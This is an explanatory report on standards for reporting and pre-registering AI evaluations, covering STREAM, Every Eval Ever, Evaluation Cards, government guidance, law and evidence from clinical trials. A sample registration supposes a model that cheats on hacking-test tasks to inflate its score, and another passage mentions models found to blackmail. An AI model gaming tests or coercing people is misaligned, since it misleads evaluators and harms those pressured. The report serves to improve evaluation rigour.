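STREAM doesn't cover uplift trials, so readers can't use it to grade the reporting of the trials by OpenAI, Anthropic and Active Site. McCaslin and colleagues excluded uplift trials because studies with human participants raise further questions, such as how researchers recruited people and whether a harmless task is a good substitute for a dangerous one. They offer preliminary advice for these trials and refer researchers to medical guidelines, including CONSORT, which lists what a report on a randomised trial should contain.

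The standard also grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it thoroughly. Most criteria apply only to the tests a developer chooses to include, so a company that ran ten benchmarks and left out the two with the most alarming results could still get full marks for the other eight. One criterion requires developers to give results for important variations of a reported test, or to state that they didn't try any. Another gives full credit only if the report describes other important evidence, but the developer decides what is important.

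### Three model reports graded

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met in full by at least one. Descriptions of individual tests met a much smaller share. In the o3 report, one description at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, and another met 8 of 22. The best description in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. No report gave an example question from its benchmarks or full details of how the testers had prompted the model.

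One of their examples shows how a missing detail can hide a change in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the first version may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but readers had no way to know how much the choice mattered. Because SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, the example supports explaining the choice of test but isn't evidence that OpenAI ignored advice.

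Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had beaten experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, which is more informative than Google's comparison with its own earlier models. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had, as disclosed in a note under the chart. Adding a human score without checking that the humans and the model took the same test can create a new misleading comparison.

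All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They partly compensated by having two people grade most of the tests independently and by sending their assessments to the companies for comment.

### A shared format for results

STREAM specifies what developers should report, but comparing thousands of results also requires machine-readable records. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared file format and a public database for such records. It cites LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, for which researchers had reported MMLU scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% because they used different evaluation harnesses.

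Each record lists who ran the test, whether they were independent of the developer, which model and settings they used, how they accessed the model, and what the score measures. It can also include the model's answer to every question. Software converts results from three widely used harnesses into the format. The database keeps conflicting results, so both LLaMA scores remain visible. Contributors can fix errors in a record only by adding an explicit correction.

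By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an article from one of the organisations behind the project, later put the number at about 230,000. It also reported that model providers named the platform that served their model only 2% of the time, and gave important settings, such as the randomness of the model's answers, less than 25% of the time. When the team repeated some tests from a public leaderboard, the results mostly matched the official ones. Where they didn't, the team traced the difference to flaws in the procedure, which are much easier to find with detailed records.

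### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a public tool they built on this database. They first reviewed 52 papers on good evaluation practice and interviewed technical and policy specialists. The tool combines test results from Every Eval Ever, descriptions of benchmarks that an AI model compiled from published documents, and basic facts about each model. It also matches up the different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark.

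The tool traces each score to the exact measurement behind it. For example, it traces a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of maths problems, to accuracy on one part of a 500-problem version. The card warns readers if settings are missing, documentation is thin, only one party has reported the score, or results from different testers diverge. A research view lists the technical details, and a summary view explains the warnings in plain language for officials and other non-specialists.

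In June 2026 the tool covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, but the main text gives 101,955 and 12. The discrepancies are too small to affect the findings.

Reuel and colleagues report that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6%, so this setting alone accounts for nearly all of the 96.5%. The randomness setting, called temperature, was missing from 93.9%, but users can't choose it for some reasoning models. Developers may also have published settings that are missing from the database, in documents that nobody had added to it.

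They also found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an independent tester had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent testers' records contained 16.6%. This comparison is more informative because it covers the same models and benchmarks, although the two groups may publish their settings in different places.

The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented, with a median of 10.7% of the required information, or 3 of 28 fields. But much of this information comes from AI-compiled descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The median benchmark therefore probably had no such description, so the figure partly reflects how many descriptions the project had compiled.

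The paper gives two very different figures for how often testers disagree. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Among the remaining combinations, results diverged by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. Among the 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure, the share was 51.9%, the figure the paper's introduction highlights. Readers need to know the denominator to interpret either figure. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, since it amounts to only two answers on a benchmark with 40 questions.

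### Guidance from Canada and the United States

Canada's industry department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. It proposes that every report give the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations including statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. The advice applies to all kinds of evaluation, including the uplift trials that STREAM leaves out. It distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

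ISED recommends including a confidence interval in almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 might not be more capable. The warning is sound, but overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two scores differ. With the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the intervals would be about 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%. These overlap slightly, but the 4-point difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is statistically significant.

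Publishing each model's answers makes the comparison still more precise, because both models took the same questions and readers can compare them question by question. Suppose that on 50 of the 1,000 questions only the better model was right, and on 10 only the other was. The standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.8 points, instead of 1.6 if the models had answered different questions. Every Eval Ever accepts these answers but doesn't require them.

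The American guidance goes further into how to plan and run a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is voluntary and covers tests that software can run and score. Its three parts deal with choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July the international AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) still linked to the initial draft, so NIST had probably not finished the final version by then.

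The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, which is the subject of many disputes over AI evaluations. It refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents for tests of AI agents, which raise extra questions about harnesses and reliability.

Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, argued that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should make reliability a main objective. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task on every try. Both score about 70%. But if a customer needs the same task done correctly five times in a row, the first agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks and the second on about 17%. Readers can distinguish the two agents only if the report gives results for repeated runs of each task.

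NIST has also published a statistical companion, NIST AI 800-3. It analyzes results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, using a type of statistical model that can account for some questions being harder than others. In many cases, this method measures the uncertainty of a score more precisely than current methods do.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must contain the results of relevant evaluations and explain how the developer ran and scored them, how it got the model to perform well, and, where that applies, how the scores compare with human performance.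 It must also include at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random to prevent the developer from showing only reassuring examples.

The public may see much less than the AI Office. Signatories agree to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken safeguards. The AI Office may therefore be able to check figures that outside critics can't.

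California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't prescribe a harness, a number of runs or a confidence interval. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. In principle, the ban could cover a summary that misleads by omitting important uncertainty.

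The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their safety tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law.

These rules concern severe risks, so they have little bearing on claims about ordinary performance. California's law, for instance, would not have required Meta to publish the Arena scores of the Llama versions it tested privately.

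### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Companies often write model reports under tight deadlines, and a long checklist takes time to complete. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria, and they provide a template. This is convincing for facts the testers already know, such as the number of questions or runs. Recruiting experts for a human comparison costs much more, but STREAM lets developers who don't do so explain why and offer another comparison.

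To reduce the reporting burden, Reuel and colleagues instead use software that extracts what it can from existing sources. They note that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Better records can also save money by reducing the need to repeat tests. According to IBM Research, repeating the tests in the Every Eval Ever database could cost up to $370,000, not counting more expensive work such as tests of agents.

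Publishing a set of questions about weapons could help an attacker, and a public test can end up in the training data of later models. STREAM asks for only one example question, with sensitive parts removed. ISED suggests keeping part of a test private and describing how the evaluators made it. For other sensitive details, STREAM gives credit if the developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body publicly confirms the relevant facts.

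The same method can protect trade secrets, but readers then can't recompute the result and have to trust the independent body, as they do with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. The body can make its statement more useful by specifying what it checked and whether the conclusion depends on the hidden evidence.

A developer could also fill in every box without telling readers much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. They also had five people use a late draft to grade two reports, to check whether their grades agreed. ISED warns that overly rigid standards can encourage gaming. Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards accept incomplete records, and Evaluation Cards highlight what is missing without giving a grade. Accepting partial records brings in many more results, but puts less pressure on developers to complete them.

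Even a complete report is of limited use if nobody answers questions about it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, proposes that every report link to a form for challenging its claims and name the team that must respond. Developers would publish deadlines and the criteria for their decisions, and correct confirmed errors or run further tests. Such a process would have helped the journalist who had to compare archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement to discover that its scores had changed.

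### Whether the standards work

None of the studies behind these standards shows that reporting improved or disputes became rarer after developers adopted the standards. Reed and colleagues graded reports published before STREAM existed, so their results are a baseline. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time, but didn't measure this. Reuel and colleagues describe the public record at one point in time.

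A fair test of a reporting standard would grade reports from before and after a developer adopted it, along with reports from developers that hadn't, since reporting might improve anyway. The graders shouldn't know which group each report belonged to. Evaluation Cards could supply some of the data because the tool can track missing fields over time, but researchers would have to distinguish better reporting from better data collection.

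The number of disputes may be a poor measure of how well a reporting standard works. Mathematica's release of the full voucher data led to years of argument, but it also let both teams work out which of their choices caused the disagreement.

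## Pre-registration and outside checks

Pre-registration can show whether researchers made their choices before seeing the results, which even a complete report can't show. Researchers upload their hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis to an archive that records the time. They can keep the plan private until they publish the paper, when readers can compare the two. Researchers may still change the analysis or explore the data further, as long as they say so.

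For a registered report, a journal reviews the study's plan and, before anyone knows the results, decides whether to publish it. The journal then can't reject the paper for lacking a significant effect, so the researchers don't need to find one to get published.

Several teams can also analyse the same data independently. This shows how much the results depend on the choice of analysis, though it doesn't stop anyone from picking an analysis for its result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a large project of this kind in the social and behavioural sciences. In 74% of the reanalyses, researchers reached the same general conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. Disputes over a headline figure are often about the size of an effect, on which analysts agree less than on the general conclusion.

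### Heart trials and psychology papers

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

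Registration could explain the fall if researchers had previously picked their main outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to make one of those the main outcome, between 48% and 56% of the trials could have reported success, about the same share as before 2000. But this doesn't show that the earlier researchers picked their main outcomes that way.

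The comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall, because every trial in the later group was both newer and registered. Kaplan and Irvin found that trials used a placebo as the comparator about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparators are an unlikely explanation. However, later trials may have tested less promising drugs, or enrolled patients whose usual treatment had already improved. Results can also become less favourable as research on a treatment accumulates. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that very large trials tended to have less favourable results than the smaller trials before them, and that smaller trials published afterwards were less favourable too.

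The dates also weaken the case for registration. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the US registry opened. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication. Many of the researchers therefore probably registered after their trials had started.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports in psychology. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in publication bias or false positives a "plausible factor" in this difference. But researchers chose which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for repeating earlier studies or testing ideas they doubt. O’Mahony (2023) wrote in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research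 Literature* that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format reduces bias, and set out to compare registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers.

Selective publication or analysis probably contributed to the 96%, whatever explains the lower rate in registered reports. If studies have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only 80% of them should find support even when every hypothesis is true. To reach 96% without such selection, psychologists would need unusually large studies and hypotheses that were almost always right.

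### When researchers depart from the plan

Registration does little good if nobody compares the plan with the paper. The COMPare project, led by the British doctor Ben Goldacre, did this for trials in leading medical journals and found that researchers often left out registered outcomes and added new ones without saying so.

Psychologists also depart from their registered plans. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 registrations with the resulting articles. Researchers left out a registered hypothesis in 52% of the studies assessed, added an unregistered one in 57%, and changed a hypothesis's predicted direction in 18%. Some omissions may be harmless, for instance if researchers report one registered experiment in a separate paper. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, point out that following a plan isn't always possible or even desirable.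 The problem is undisclosed changes, which readers can discover only by checking the registration themselves.

### Registering AI tests

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a six-phase procedure for evaluating AI systems. Evaluators decide on the test's purpose, its design and a project plan, and register all three before they collect data, analyse it and draw conclusions. Finally, they add a report to the registration that explains every departure from the plan.

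A dishonest evaluator could run the test first and register it afterwards. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that the evaluator can't make to a completed test. They demonstrate the procedure on five existing studies and one hypothetical one. This shows that evaluators could apply it to different kinds of test, but not that it makes results more reliable. Carro and colleagues say it suits uplift trials less well and may be counterproductive for exploratory work or tests with very short deadlines. Short deadlines are a serious problem because companies often test models shortly before release. A company could avoid much of the delay by registering one set of tests and using it for several models.

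STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Under the literal wording, a developer that did not register its interpretation could still get full credit by saying so.

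In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells the British and American government institutes beforehand which results would make it raise a model's risk level. At least three of five conditions must hold, one of which is that AI raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Active Site's laboratory trial would clearly have fallen short of that condition, since the upper end of its interval for the difference was 6.9 points. But even tripling the novices' success rate, from 6.6% to about 20%, would not have met it. Registering a threshold prevents a developer from moving it after seeing the result, but doesn't show that the threshold was sensible.

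The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials cover the uplift studies that STREAM leaves out. Their 33 items include registering the trial, naming one primary outcome, keeping the model version fixed, and disclosing support from AI companies. They also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a new field can set bad precedents. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down has a P value of about 0.03, by a rough calculation from its confidence interval, so it would count only as suggestive evidence.

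A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level has only about a 50% chance at 0.005, and would need about 70% more participants to get back to 80%. That trade-off may be reasonable for claims about productivity, but in a trial of AI help with weapons, the stricter threshold would repeat the problem with OpenAI's correction for multiple tests. The guidelines do recommend considering equivalence tests when researchers want to show that an effect is small. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves trials.

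### A sample registration

Researchers can register the wording of their conclusions as well as the analysis. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI abilities, did this with "framing maps" that tied each possible result to a statement in the abstract. It reports that its registration predates the preprint. A registration also has to predate the analysis to show that nobody chose the wording to fit the results.

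A short registration for a hypothetical test of a model's hacking ability could look like this:

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Number of tasks solved out of 200 private tasks, with one run per task |
| Model and harness | Named model version with refusals removed; fixed harness version, tools and spending limit |
| Exclusions | None; if a task crashes twice, mark it as disputed |
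| Cheating | Two reviewers check every successful run; if either finds cheating, mark it as disputed |
| Counting | Low count: disputed tasks are failures. High count: disputed tasks are successes |
| Threshold | 20% of tasks, chosen by outside security experts |
| High count of 28 or fewer | "On this test, the model is below the threshold." |
| Low count of 52 or more | "On this test, the model is above the threshold." |
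| Any other result | "This test does not show whether the model is above or below the threshold." The developer applies the stronger safeguards |
| Other runs | Publish the score of every other run of this test on any version of the model |

The limits of 28 and 52 come from the 95% confidence interval. With 200 tasks, the interval lies entirely below 20% if the model solves 28 or fewer, and entirely above 20% if it solves 52 or more.

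Suppose the model solves 24 tasks honestly and cheats on another 30. Without a registered rule, its developer could report 12% and call the model safe, while a critic could report 27% and call it dangerous. Under this plan, both would have to report that the test was inconclusive. The developer would also have a reason to use more tasks next time, because more tasks would narrow the range of inconclusive results.

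### Changing models, surprises and private plans

One objection to registration is that AI changes too quickly. A trial can last months, and a developer may replace the model before the trial ends. Researchers can often keep using one version, as the 2026 guidelines recommend, or analyse the versions separately. They can also make use of the rapid changes.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a way to limit researchers' ability to try different models and settings until they get the result they want. After testing 14 existing models, its authors registered their datasets, 11 configurations and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026. They also registered which future models would qualify, and later tested six of them. The first was the main test, and the rest were exploratory. The authors couldn't have tried the analysis on those models before registering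 it, because the models hadn't been released. This safeguard is weaker for a developer, which can test its own next model long before release.

Another objection is that a fixed plan would prevent researchers from following up surprises. Carro and colleagues reply that researchers can still explore, provided they label the results as exploratory. Active Site labelled its 1.4-fold estimate this way. Researchers who discover an unexpected behaviour, such as blackmail, can also register the final scenario and test it on models they didn't use to develop it.

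*Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a stricter approach for systems that developers keep improving. The study fixed the dataset, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the main test, limited how often the system could be modified, and kept the failed attempts. Test data that the researchers had already seen could no longer serve as independent confirmation of a later version.

Too many changes can make a registration hard to use, even if researchers disclose them all. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports 147 logged amendments to its own plan. Few readers will check them all, so it helps that the paper discloses the ones affecting its hypotheses at the points where they matter. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that committing to a type of model too early can be needlessly restrictive, and that registration doesn't guarantee that a test measures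 the right thing.

Private registration is harder to check because outsiders can't see the plan. A developer can give the plan to a government institute or publish a hash, which is a short code calculated from the document. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether the text has changed.

A hash doesn't show that the developer wrote the plan before running the test. The developer could also register ten different plans and reveal only the one that suits the result. An independent body could prevent this by keeping a numbered list of all the developer's registrations and confirming that each one led to a report.

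*PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal for a pre-commitment tool, says that Evaluation Cards found registration information for 0.0% of its 635 benchmarks. The proposal's author has an interest in showing a need for the tool, and many of those benchmarks lacked detailed descriptions, so some registrations may be missing from the data. Even allowing for this, registration so far appears to be very rare.

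### Checks after the results are in

Most of the AI disputes began with tests that nobody had publicly registered. The best remedy depends on what people disagree about.

Shared data can settle disputes about analysis. Krueger and Zhu's reanalysis, for example, showed how much the voucher estimate depended on leaving out the kindergartners. Shared code also helps others find mistakes. The 2026 guidelines cite research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code. But reanalysis can't recover measurements that nobody made, and finding out whether a result was luck requires a new study. According to the same guidelines, only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them with new data.

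Evaluators with inside access, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, can help when the dispute is about evidence a company won't publish. Redactions still limit what the public can check, so the company and the evaluators could agree, before the evaluators see any results, on a few summary figures that the company can't redact. For Anthropic, these could include the central estimate of its research speed-up and the uncertainty around it.

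Opponents can also design a study together, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. They agree on the test in advance, and each side records which results would change its mind. This works best when the two sides expect different results. OpenAI and ARC Prize, for example, could agree on what counts as a general-purpose harness and then test rival models with equivalent features. The results would show how much of Astra's lead depends on the harness. They wouldn't settle whether a model's intelligence includes managing its own memory, because that depends on what people want the benchmark to measure.

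A joint evaluation doesn't help much if the partners leave the disputed choices open, as Mathematica and Peterson's group did when they evaluated the New York vouchers.
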